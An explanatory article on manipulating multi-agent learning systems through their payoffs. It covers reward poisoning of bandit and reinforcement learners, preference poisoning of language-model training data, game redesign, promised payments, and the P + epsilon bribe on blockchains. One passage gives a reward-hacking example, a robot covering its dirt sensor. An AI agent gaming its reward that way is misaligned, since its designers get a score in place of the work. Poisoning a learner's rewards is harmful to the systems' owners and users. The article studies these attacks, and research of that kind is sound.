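# Manipulating multi-agent learning systems through the payoffs they learn from

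## How agents learn from payoffs and how an outsider can change them

A multi-agent learning system is a group of computer programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment and improve by trial and error. Each agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored well. This number is called a payoff, reward or utility. Some authors instead use a loss, which the agent tries to minimize. Pricing and bidding programs can learn this way, and researchers use the same method to train simulated robots, vehicles and taxpayers.

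Agents usually receive their payoffs from outside, from a market, a simulator, a sensor or a database. Whoever can alter a payoff, or the rule that sets it, can influence what the whole group learns without touching the agents' own programs. The manipulator may be a government that sets a tax, a platform that pays a bonus, or an intruder who falsifies data. In the doctoral thesis *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, Wu (2024) gives examples of hostile manipulation. An attacker might disrupt traffic by making autonomous vehicles behave abnormally, teach robots a wrong procedure, or misinform economic agents about the state of the economy so that they invest or save badly.

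### Games and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions, one per player. Such a combination is called an action profile. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and each suspect can stay silent or confess. Wu states the payoffs as losses, which can be read as years in prison. The first number in each cell is player 1's loss.

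| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

Player 1 serves one year less by confessing, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 stays silent, player 1 serves one year instead of two, and if player 2 confesses, four instead of five. An action that beats every alternative, whatever the others do, is strictly dominant. Confessing is strictly dominant for player 2 too, so both confess and serve four years each, although they would have served two each if both had stayed silent.

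Mutual confession is also a Nash equilibrium, an action profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Dominance is a stronger property, because a player with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Many games have equilibria but no dominant actions. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so the game has two equilibria and neither driver has a dominant action. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three actions with equal probability.

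### Learning a game by trial

This reasoning assumes that the players can read the table, but learning agents often cannot. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021), a player starts without knowing the game and, after each round, sees only its own loss for the action it took, not the other players' actions or losses. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever does not learn what another lever would have paid.

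The usual yardstick for such a learner is regret, the gap between the loss it actually ran up and the loss of the best single action in hindsight. For one player after *T* rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{b}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell_t(x_t,y_t)-\ell_t(b,y_t)\bigr]$$

where $x_t$ is the player's action in round *t*, $y_t$ stands for everyone else's actions, $\ell_t$ gives the player's loss in that round, and *b* runs over the single actions that the player could have repeated throughout. Suppose player 1 stays silent for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma while player 2 confesses in 60 of them. Player 1 loses 60 × 5 + 40 × 2 = 380. Confessing every time would have cost 60 × 4 + 40 × 1 = 280, so the regret is 100, or exactly 1 per round of silence.

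A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as play continues. Its total regret may still grow, but only sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of rounds. EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, has regret of order √*T* over *T* rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round a player stays silent adds 1 to that player's regret, so no-regret players end up confessing in nearly every round.

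The guarantee is weaker when there is no dominant action. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average play of no-regret learners approximates a Nash equilibrium. In general games it approximates only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Drivers obeying a traffic light are an example. Ma and colleagues also point out that the regret formula holds the other players' past actions fixed, although a player who had acted differently would probably have changed how the others played.

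Many tasks have several steps, and an action now affects what is possible later. A Markov game models such tasks. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives each agent a reward for every state and joint action, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. For example, two warehouse robots in a narrow aisle are playing a Markov game, because whether the first robot waits affects both its delivery time and where the two stand a moment later. Each agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action (or probabilities over actions) to each state. With only one agent, the Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning.

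### Why learners are open to manipulation

Under bandit feedback, an agent may receive only its payoff and so have nothing to check it against. An agent that knows neither the payoff table nor the other players' actions cannot easily tell a falsified loss from a change in an opponent's play.

The no-regret guarantee does not protect the learner from manipulation, because it applies to the losses the learner receives. If someone replaces those losses, the guarantee holds for the replacements, which define a different game from the one the designers intended.

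Equilibria also depend on payoffs that players rarely receive. In the table above, mutual confession is stable because a player who stays silent while the other confesses loses 5 instead of 4. Players rarely receive that payoff once both have learned to confess. Suppose a manipulator changes only the two cells in which exactly one player confesses, so that both players lose 3 there. A silent player now loses 2 instead of 3 if the other player is silent, and 3 instead of 4 if the other confesses. Silence is therefore strictly dominant, and no-regret players will move from mutual confession to mutual silence, even though the losses for those two outcomes have not changed. Ma and colleagues call the general technique game redesign.

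### The first attacks, on a single learner

The multi-agent work grew out of attacks on single learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies the simplest case, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. News sites use such algorithms to choose which article to show, with clicks as the reward. The attacker sees which arm the learner picked and the true reward, and may subtract an amount before passing the reward on. It wants the learner to pick a target arm that is not the best one in all but a sublinear number of rounds, while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

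An attacker who knew the true averages could simply lower the reward of every other arm to just below the target's average and leave the target alone. The learner would then rank the target first and pick the others only for occasional exploration, which good bandit algorithms do a number of times proportional to log *T*. The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the total change also grows like log *T*. Raising the target's reward would produce the same ranking but require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to add to the reward every time the learner picked the target. Nearly all later work on manipulation with small total changes relies on this asymmetry.

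Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can do nearly as well without knowing the averages. The attacker keeps running averages and, whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, subtracts just enough to hold that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin shrinks as data on the target accumulate. Subtracting a fixed amount would fail if that amount were smaller than the largest gap between the target and a better arm. They proved that the total amount subtracted grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds against two popular algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the best average and sometimes explores at random, while UCB adds a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. In a simulation with two arms, ε-greedy picked the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB picked the inferior arm in all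 but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in only 156 without it.

These were toy experiments, and the proofs put no limit on how much the attacker may subtract at once. In the UCB runs, the attacker made a large change near the start and small ones afterwards. A monitor that checked the early rounds for outliers might well have caught the large change.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extended reward poisoning to "adversarial" bandit algorithms, which keep their regret low even if an opponent picks the rewards. The theory behind these algorithms assumes that the rewards are real and worth having, which falsified rewards are not. The paper also proved a lower bound on how much an attacker must alter the rewards if it does not tailor its attack to the victim's algorithm, and the paper's own attack matches that bound.

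Some environments resist reward poisoning. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) found an exact condition for when an attack can succeed in Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of a list of features. The attacker needs substitute rewards, within a size limit, that leave rewards along the target policy unchanged but make each target action better than every alternative by some positive margin in every state the policy visits. A convex quadratic program can determine whether such rewards exist. If they do, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner with total tampering that grows more slowly than the length of play. If they don't, success requires tampering proportional to the length of play, even against an ordinary algorithm with no defences. Roughly, this is because the attacker can't change the rewards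 of actions that share features independently, so lowering an alternative's reward may also lower the target's. The theorem assumes an attacker with full knowledge. The test also separated easy targets from hard ones in approximate linear versions of more realistic environments, though Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may guarantee nothing about the original, non-linear environments.

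### What manipulators touch, know, want and pay

The cases differ first in what the manipulator can reach.

| What the manipulator changes | Example | Effect on the real payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff rule | A tax, a subsidy, a new scoring rule | They change |
| The observed payoff | An intruder alters rewards on their way from a simulator to an agent | None |
| The stored record | Someone edits a log of past actions and rewards before agents learn from it | None |
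| Side payments | A third party pays for a certain action | The game's own payoffs stay, and the payment comes on top |
| Signals about future payoffs | False market information makes a trade look profitable | None directly; the agent's expectation changes |

Changing the observed payoff or the stored record is called reward poisoning. A learner that receives the same number either way cannot tell poisoning from a change of rule, but the consequences for its owner differ. An agent that changes its behaviour because of a tax is better off for doing so, while an agent with falsified rewards may settle on an action that hurts it. Stored records have recently begun to include human judgments, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends poisoning to the preference data that developers use to train language models.

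Attackers also differ in what they know. In Liu and Lai's classification, a white-box attacker has full information about the game. A gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' algorithms, but is given a target policy. A black-box attacker lacks even the target policy and must learn from its own rewards which behaviour would serve it best. The designer in Ma and colleagues' work knows the original game and a bound on how fast the players' regret grows. These assumptions determine how widely a theorem applies in practice. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that attacks that assume less knowledge fit more situations but are harder to design and usually weaker.

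Manipulators' goals vary more than the mathematics does. Ma and colleagues treat two goals as the same problem: a benevolent designer wants everyone to volunteer for a common cause, while a malicious one wants a combination of actions that benefits only itself. In Liu and Lai's work, the attacker can aim for a fixed target policy or for whatever policy maximises a reward function it has chosen. An attacker may also just want to cause damage, such as by increasing a learner's regret.

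Whether a manipulation appears to have a low cost can depend on how the cost is counted. Most of the results count only changes to payoffs that agents receive, so the altered prisoner's dilemma costs nothing in any round in which both players stay silent. Ma and colleagues mention an alternative that counts the changes in all cells of the table, played or not. Under that measure, the same alteration costs 8 in every round (each of the two cells moves one player's loss from 5 to 3 and the other's from 1 to 3), or 8 million over a million rounds, even if nobody ever confesses. The first measure suits a party who pays out money as events happen, and the second may suit a legislature that has to defend every clause of a new rule. For an intruder who falsifies numbers, either total is only a rough proxy for effort and the risk of detection, as the large early change in the UCB simulation suggests.

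The risk of detection is also why researchers often restrict the values a manipulator may use. A player of rock-paper-scissors expects to win, lose or tie, so a loss of 7 would reveal the manipulation. Liu and Lai proved that if the altered average rewards must stay within the normal range, then in some Markov games no reward-only attack of the memoryless type they study can succeed at sublinear cost. In their example, the target policy already gives some agent the worst possible reward. The attacker cannot make the alternatives any worse than that, and raising the target's reward means altering it in every round, so the cost grows linearly.

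### Problems that resemble payoff manipulation

An opponent can defeat a learning agent by playing well against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker cannot alter the environment or the victims and acts only through its own agents, which it places among them. These agents' behaviour affects what the victims earn, since payoffs in a game depend on everyone's actions, but the rule that turns actions into payoffs stays the same and the victims see their true payoffs.

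Other attackers disturb what agents observe and leave the payoffs unchanged. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an adversary that intercepts some agents' sensor data and perturbs it slightly before each decision. Because this happens after training, when the policies are fixed, the agents' behaviour should recover once the interference stops. A poisoned payoff, by contrast, alters the policy during learning, and the altered policy remains after the attack. Attackers can also replace an agent's chosen action with another, as in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020). This influences the reward only indirectly, because the reward is still drawn at random from the substitute action's distribution.

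In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in its own reward without any outsider being involved. For example, a cleaning robot might score well by covering its dirt sensor, and the designer who wrote the reward would need to fix it. Reward shaping resembles manipulation but is benign. A designer adds payoffs to speed up learning and normally chooses them so that the best policy stays the same, whereas a manipulator changes payoffs to change the policy.

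### What changes with more than one learner

With one learner, the attacker only has to make the target policy the best one, and a competent algorithm will find it. According to Wu, having several learners complicates this in three ways. First, there is no single optimal policy, because each learner's best policy depends on what the others do, and a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Second, some equilibria are hard to compute or require the learners to coordinate, so the learners may never reach the one an attacker installs. Third, the only equilibrium may require random play, as in rock-paper-scissors, which is never necessary with a single learner.

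The prisoner's dilemma shows why several equilibria are a problem for a manipulator. Suppose the manipulator raises the lone confessor's loss from 1 to 3 and leaves the lone silent player's loss at 5. Mutual silence becomes an equilibrium, because a player who confesses alone now loses 3 instead of 2. But mutual confession is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to silence alone loses 5 instead of 4, so players who have already learned to confess have no reason to stop. This is why so many attacks aim to make the target action strictly dominant, so that each agent learns to play it whatever the others do.

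Treating the learners as separate victims can also waste effort. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which two players each choose action 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each gets 3, and if both choose 2, each gets nothing. If they differ, the one who chose 1 gets 1 and the other gets 2. Action 1 is better by one unit whatever the other player does, so an attacker whose target is (1, 1) need not change anything. But if the other player's action is removed from the record, action 1 earns 3 or 1 in each learner's data, and action 2 earns 2 or 0. These ranges overlap, so an attacker who works on each record alone may change rewards to create a preference that the game already provides.

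An attacker can also exploit the connection between learners. When one agent changes its behaviour, the payoffs of all the others change, and they adapt in turn. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, proved that an attacker can move the whole group away from its equilibrium by corrupting what a single agent observes. The proof applies to a class of games that includes firms competing over how much to produce.

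## Promised payments that move players at little or no cost

A manipulator with no access to the payoff rule or to anyone's data can still promise to pay players if certain outcomes occur, provided it has money and a reputation for keeping its word. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) calculated what this costs in *K-Implementation*. Their payer observes the players' actions, and the players trust it to pay, but it cannot fine them, forbid actions or change the rules. The *k* is the amount the payer still owes once the players do what it wants, which can be much less than the amount it promised.

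In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 for using the fast one alone and 4 for using the slow one alone. If they share a provider, each gets half as much. The payer wants them to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose slow. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

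| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses fast** | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2), and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, and the payer owes nothing. The original game already had two equilibria, each with one agent on the fast provider and the other on the slow one. The promises only determined which agent got the fast provider.

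### The price of a target

For any target profile *z* in a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr]$$

where $U_i$ is player *i*'s payoff, $z_i$ is its own part of the target, $z_{-i}$ is everyone else's part, and $x_i$ runs over all of its actions. In words, the payer works out the most that each player could gain by leaving the target alone, and adds up these gains. No term can be negative, because $x_i$ may be the target action itself.

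The payer can't spend less than the formula gives, because each player must do at least as well by staying as by leaving when everyone else plays the target, and only a payment at the target can offset any gain from leaving. The payer needn't spend more, because it can promise each player a large sum for sticking to its own part in every cell where somebody else has left the target. These promises make the target action weakly dominant (never worse than an alternative and sometimes better), and they never fall due if everyone plays the target. The payment rule printed in the proof is slightly too loose, since it only requires the extra promise to be positive in some off-target cell, when the promise must outweigh the gain from leaving in every such cell. The formula still holds, because these promises cost nothing at the target.

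Every term of the sum is zero exactly when the target is an existing Nash equilibrium, so a payer can move players to any such equilibrium, but to no other target, for free.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual confession therefore costs nothing. For mutual silence *k* = 2, because each player could gain 1 by confessing alone. The payer could give a silent player 1 if the other is also silent and 2 if the other confesses. Against a silent opponent, a player then loses 1 whether they confess or stay silent. Against a confessor, they lose 3 by staying silent and 4 by confessing. The payer owes the two players a total of 2 in every round for as long as it wants the silence to last, or 2 million over a million rounds. The redesign in the previous section produced the same silence at no cost, but only by fining the lone confessor, and someone who can only make payments cannot impose fines.

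When a player has private information, there may be no payments that make the payer's plan dominant. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who privately learns which of two situations it is in, and a payer who wants it to choose U in the first and D in the second. The plan is already an equilibrium, but the payer sees only the action and so must offer the same payments in both situations. If the other player departs from the plan, U earns 7 less than D in the first situation and 1 more in the second. No payments can make the plan dominant, because the payment for U would have to be at least 7 more than the payment for D to correct the first situation and at least 1 less to correct the second.

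### The P + epsilon bribe

Monderer and Tennenholtz allow the payer to act for the community or for itself, and an attacker can use the zero-cost result just as well. SchellingCoin was a proposal for settling questions of fact on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep without a central authority. Users vote on whether a statement is true, and each user who votes with the majority gets a reward *P*, while the rest get nothing. Users therefore do best by voting as they expect the others to vote, so the game has two equilibria, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone lies. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how an outsider could exploit this, and credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

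Suppose the honest vote is 0 and the attacker wants the outcome to be 1. The attacker commits to paying *P* + ε, slightly more than the reward *P*, to everyone who voted 1, but only if the majority votes 0.

| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote 0** | *P* | *P* + ε (the bribe) |
| **Most others vote 1** | 0 | *P* (the normal reward) |

Voting 1 is now better in both rows. If the voters follow their incentives, the majority votes 1, so the condition for the bribe isn't met and the attacker pays nothing. The bribe works like the large off-target promises in *K-Implementation*.

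The attack needs very little coordination. If the reward is 10 and the bribe is 10.10, a voter who is certain that the attack will fail still earns 0.10 more by lying, and one who is certain that it will succeed earns 10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. Because the attacker carries the risk of failure, voters who care more about the payment than about the truth don't have to agree on anything or believe that the attack will succeed.

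The voters must also believe the attacker's promise. Buterin suggests that the attacker could write it into a contract that executes automatically on the blockchain, stake its reputation, or use a trusted escrow service. That takes capital, even if the attacker never spends it. The attack costs nothing only when it works. If 400 of 1,000 voters lie and 600 stay honest, the attacker loses the vote and still owes 4,040.

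Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin, whose miners spend computing power to add blocks of transactions to a ledger. When two versions of the ledger competed, miners at the time earned 25 bitcoins per block, but only on the version that won. An attacker who wants to reverse its own past payments needs miners to switch to a version that omits them. It promises 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mines on its version if that version loses, so switching earns a miner more whichever version wins. The amount it must promise depends on the mining reward and the number of blocks involved, and may be far less than the price of half the world's mining equipment. Buterin concluded that, by this measure, Bitcoin's design had virtually no security margin. He acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived in practice, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic to leave attackers unsure of success.

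One of several counter-measures he considered lets the next round of voting decide who earned a reward in this round, so an attacker has to corrupt all future rounds as well. But if the attacker pays everyone in some distant round, voters in the round before will expect the corruption and go along with it, and so on back to the present. The attacker's deposit also has to be very large but not infinite, because people value distant rewards less.

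Paul Sztorc's simpler idea is to require large deposits from voters and put more of that money at risk the closer the vote is. When the vote is nearly even, voters in the minority lose their whole deposit, so the bribe must exceed the deposit instead of a single reward. The attack still works, but only for an attacker who can prove they have that much money.

Voters could also try to cheat the attacker by each voting honestly with probability 0.6 and dishonestly with probability 0.4. The truth would normally win, and those who voted dishonestly would collect the bribe. Buterin objects that an individual's expected return changes almost linearly with the probability of lying. If lying pays more than honesty, then lying all the time pays more than lying 40% of the time, so the scheme fails.

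Spreading power among many participants may not help either. The economist Eric Budish bounded the cost of bribing miners by their expected loss if the attack succeeded. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) showed that the true cost can be lower. A small miner barely changes the attack's chance of success and bears little of the damage, so a small bribe can be enough.

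### Paying players who learn by trial

A voter can read a contract and act on a payment that nobody has received yet, but an agent with bandit feedback learns only from the payoffs it receives. An offer therefore changes the agent's behaviour only after it has taken the action and been paid. The payer has to spend something to move such agents to the target, even if the target is an equilibrium.

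In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) asked how much a payer must pay to move players to a given equilibrium. The payer knows the game and a bound on how fast the players' regret grows, and can't make negative payments. The goal is to have the players at the equilibrium in nearly every round, with an average payment that goes to zero.

A fixed total budget is not enough to guarantee that a payer can steer no-regret players. The proof uses two players who can coordinate on either A or B and a payer who wants B. After an initial period in which they may do something else, the players choose A whenever mutual A is an equilibrium of the game with payments included. To prevent that equilibrium, the payer has to make offers that cost it more than 1/2 in that round, so the number of such rounds is at most twice its total budget. The initial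 period lasts as many rounds as the square of the budget, so with a budget of 10, the players play anything other than A in at most 120 rounds. Their regret still remains within the usual limit. These players are deliberately stubborn and see each round's offers in advance, so ordinary algorithms may be easier to move.

The budget can, however, grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payer uses this rule:

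- a player who leaves the target gets nothing
- a player who follows the target while everyone else does gets a small bonus α
- a player who follows the target while somebody else leaves it gets 1 + α

The extra 1 compensates for anything a player could lose because of the others, and the bonus α breaks ties. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road get 1 each if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Both have learned to keep left, and the payer wants them on the right. A driver who moves right alone now gets 0 + 1 + α, compared with 1 for staying left. Once the other driver has moved, keeping right gets 1 + α, compared with 0 for keeping left. Keeping right is therefore strictly dominant by at least α.

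The cost bound follows from the players' regret. With a bonus of α, each departure from the target adds at least α to a player's regret, so a player with total regret *R* can depart at most *R*/α times. A larger bonus means fewer departures, but the payer owes it in nearly every round. For example, a single player with regret √*T*, ignoring constants, has regret 100 after 10,000 rounds, so with a bonus of 0.1 it leaves the target at most 1,000 times. The bonuses total about 1,000 and compensation for departures about another 1,000, or 0.2 per round combined. After 100 million rounds with a bonus of 0.01, the total is 2 million, but only 0.02 per round. The average payment and the distance from the target both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

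Players are harder to steer in games with several steps if the payer sees only what they did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that no fixed cap on single payments works for all such games. In their example, each player can hunt a hare alone for a small, safe reward, or join a stag hunt that pays well only if everyone joins. To tempt the first player away from hares, the payer must offer extra money in some situation that distinguishes a lone stag hunter from a successful group. That situation arises so rarely that the payment must be very large. The payer can still succeed if the cap grows with the length of play.

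| What the payer faces | Average payment and distance from target | After a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One-step game, known target | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.03 |
| One-step game, payer looks for the best equilibrium while steering | $T^{-1/6}$ | 0.10 |
| Several steps, payer sees only actual play | $T^{-1/8}$ | 0.18 |

The constants can be large, and they grow with the size of the game. In experiments on small benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker, Zhang, Farina and colleagues found the bonus and cap recommended by their theory too extreme to use, so they fixed the cap and adjusted the bonus during play. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard poker-learning algorithm to the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

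### Steering without knowing the payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the payer know the game, which is a strong one for an outsider. The payer knows only the number of agents, their available actions and the range of their payoffs, and has to infer the rest from the agents' behaviour.

Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it is unreliable when the agent is a learner. A learner reacts to its whole history, including old payments, so it may not switch even when the current payment makes that action its best choice. It may also have done so much better than any single action would have that its regret guarantee permits almost any behavior for a long time.

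Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximise its total of payoff and payment, and the payer tries to minimise it. The payer starts by offering 1 for every action. After each round it lowers the offers on the actions the agent favoured and raises the others, keeping the average across actions at 1. Averaged over the rounds, the offers approach levels that make every action equally attractive. Suppose that action A is worth 0.8 to the agent and B is worth 0.3. The average offers approach 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B, which bring both totals to 1.55. From the difference of 0.5 between the offers, the payer can infer that A is worth 0.5 more than B. It cannot learn the absolute levels, because adding the same amount to all of the agent's payoffs wouldn't change its behaviour.

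With several agents, each agent's payoffs depend on what the others do. To measure one agent's payoffs, the payer therefore sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays each 2 for obeying, more than the game itself can offer. The payer uses the single-agent method for the measurement and repeats the process for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. The signals matter because the agents are assumed to have low regret for each signal separately, so an agent's experience of being paid to obey doesn't distort the later measurement of its own payoffs.

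The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action profiles *M* and grows like 1/ε² in the permitted error ε, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The number of rounds can become very large with many agents, because ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, twenty have over a million, and the proof's bound contains the cube of *M*. A better algorithm could lower the exponent, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues also proved that learning the whole game takes a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to *M*. It is not known whether a payer can steer the agents without learning the whole game.

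The measurements also require actual payments of about 1 per round to the agent being measured and 2 to the others, in a game whose own payoffs never exceed 1. No method can avoid this in the worst case, because one agent may by default take an action that hides everyone else's preferences, and the payer must compensate it in every round it takes a different action.

After the measurements, the payer computes the outcome that gives it the most benefit net of payments and steers the agents there, paying a little extra to cover its measurement errors. Its average net benefit is within a multiple of $T^{-1/4}$ of the best that any payer, even a payer that knew the game from the start, could guarantee against no-regret learners.

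That best outcome may involve permanent payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the payments can vanish only at a correlated equilibrium, where each agent gets a private recommendation and none would gain by disobeying it. At any other outcome, some agent could gain a fixed amount per round by switching actions. Its regret would grow by that amount every round it didn't switch, so a no-regret learner will eventually switch unless the payer keeps making up the difference. For mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is again 1 per player. A payer that values mutual silence at 3 a round would pay the two players a total of 2 every round and keep 1, while one that values it at 1.5 would leave the players alone.

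### Steering or attack

Zhang, Farina and colleagues' theorems on steering apply to bad equilibria as well as good ones, though they present steering as a way to lead agents to better equilibria and their examples mostly maximise the players' total payoff. In one of their proofs, the payer wants to minimise the players' welfare. Two players each get 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't, and the worst equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which earns them nothing on average. Payments alone cannot keep the players at that equilibrium. If the payer may also send private recommendations, the general method can, at an average cost that goes to zero. The players would lose nearly everything they used to earn, even though every payment was genuine and none was negative.

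Researchers do not draw a firm line between steering learners and attacking them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues include the poisoning attack by Yao and colleagues on a group of learners in their list of earlier work on steering agents to desirable outcomes. *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) studies a manipulator that is one of three players. It changes what its two rivals earn from dealing with it, at a cost to itself, to finish with the highest total. In some games a tiny change per round is enough to win. The same method can maximise the welfare of all three players if the manipulator prefers that.

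Unlike a victim of reward poisoning, a steered agent learns from money it actually receives, so its owner could audit every payoff and find nothing false. The damage comes from how the other players respond, as in the matching game, or falls on outsiders, such as the people who rely on a bribed vote. Whether steering counts as an attack therefore depends on the target and on who bears the loss, but the cost formulas are the same either way.

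A player who pays others out of self-interest can also leave them better off. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) considers users who let their learning agents pay one another, and calls a game stable if no user has a reason to start paying. The prisoner's dilemma is not stable. Suppose player 1 pays 1.1 to player 2, in the same units as the losses, for every round in which player 2 stays silent. Player 2 then loses less by staying silent than by confessing, whatever player 1 does, so player 2 learns to stay silent while player 1 goes on confessing. Player 1's loss falls from 4 to 2.1, including the payment, and player 2's falls from 4 to 3.9.

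## Rewriting a game for players who learn by trial

A manipulator who sets the payoffs, such as a government with taxes and subsidies or an intruder between a simulator and its agents, can lower what players earn as well as raise it, whereas a payer can only raise it. This lets the manipulator hold players at a target that isn't an equilibrium without paying them forever. Ma and colleagues worked out how to use this ability when the players must discover the payoffs for themselves.

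The manipulator knows the original losses, the players' available actions and a bound on how fast the players' regret grows. Before each round, it sets a new table listing every player's loss in every cell. The players then choose their actions, which together select a cell, and each player receives its loss from that cell. The manipulator wants the players to choose the target profile in all but a sublinear number of rounds. It also wants the total size of its changes to the selected cells, added up over all rounds, to be sublinear.

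Two rules are enough for this. The first leaves the losses at the target profile unchanged, because the players will end up there in almost every round and any change would add to the manipulator's cost each time. The second makes each player's target action strictly dominant.

### The redesigned table

The basic method, called interior design, needs some room around the target. If the game's losses run from *L* to *U*, every player's loss at the target must lie at least some distance ρ from both ends. The new losses are then

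$$\ell_i(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_i^o(a^\dagger)-\left(1-\dfrac{d(a)}{M}\right)\rho & \text{if } a_i=a_i^\dagger\\[8pt] \ell_i^o(a^\dagger)+\dfrac{d(a)}{M}\,\rho & \text{if } a_i\neq a_i^\dagger\end{cases}$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the target profile, $\ell_i^o$ is player *i*'s original loss, *M* is the number of players, and *d*(*a*) counts the players who follow the target in cell *a*. A player who follows the target gets a rebate that grows with the number of players who don't. A player who leaves the target pays a surcharge that grows with the number who follow it. Switching to the target action raises *d*(*a*) by one and always lowers the player's loss by exactly (1 − 1/*M*)ρ, whatever the others do. The rebates and surcharges in each cell also cancel out, so if the losses at the target sum to zero, the new game is zero-sum.

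In the prisoner's dilemma the losses run from 1 to 5 and each player loses 2 at mutual silence, so the largest ρ that fits is 1. The formula gives these cells:

- **Both silent:** *d* = 2, so there is no rebate and both lose 2, as before.
- **One silent, one confessing:** *d* = 1. The silent player loses 2 − ½ = 1.5 instead of 5, and the confessor loses 2 + ½ = 2.5 instead of 1.
- **Both confess:** *d* = 0, so there is no surcharge and both lose 2 instead of 4.

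The last change is unnecessary because the original loss of 4 already discourages confession. Ma and colleagues therefore add a step that keeps the original loss wherever it favours the target more than the formula's value does, which restores the 4s.

| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 4 |

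Silence now beats confession by 0.5 against a silent opponent and by 2.5 against one who confesses. The extra step lowers the manipulator's cost and can speed up learning. But the rebates and surcharges no longer cancel out, so Ma and colleagues skip it when they want to keep a game zero-sum.

### Why the cost grows more slowly than play

The smallest advantage of the target action is *g* = (1 − 1/*M*)ρ. As in the proof for steering with payments, a player with total regret *R* can play other actions at most *R*/*g* times. Summing this limit over the players bounds the number of rounds in which any player is off target. The manipulator incurs a cost only in those rounds, and the payoff range limits the cost of each. If regret grows like √*T*, both the number of off-target rounds and the total attack cost grow no faster than √*T*.

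Interior design has a cost of zero in Monderer and Tennenholtz's terms, because it leaves the payoffs at the target unchanged. But as Ma and colleagues note, their players have to discover the target by exploring, so the early rounds still have a cost.

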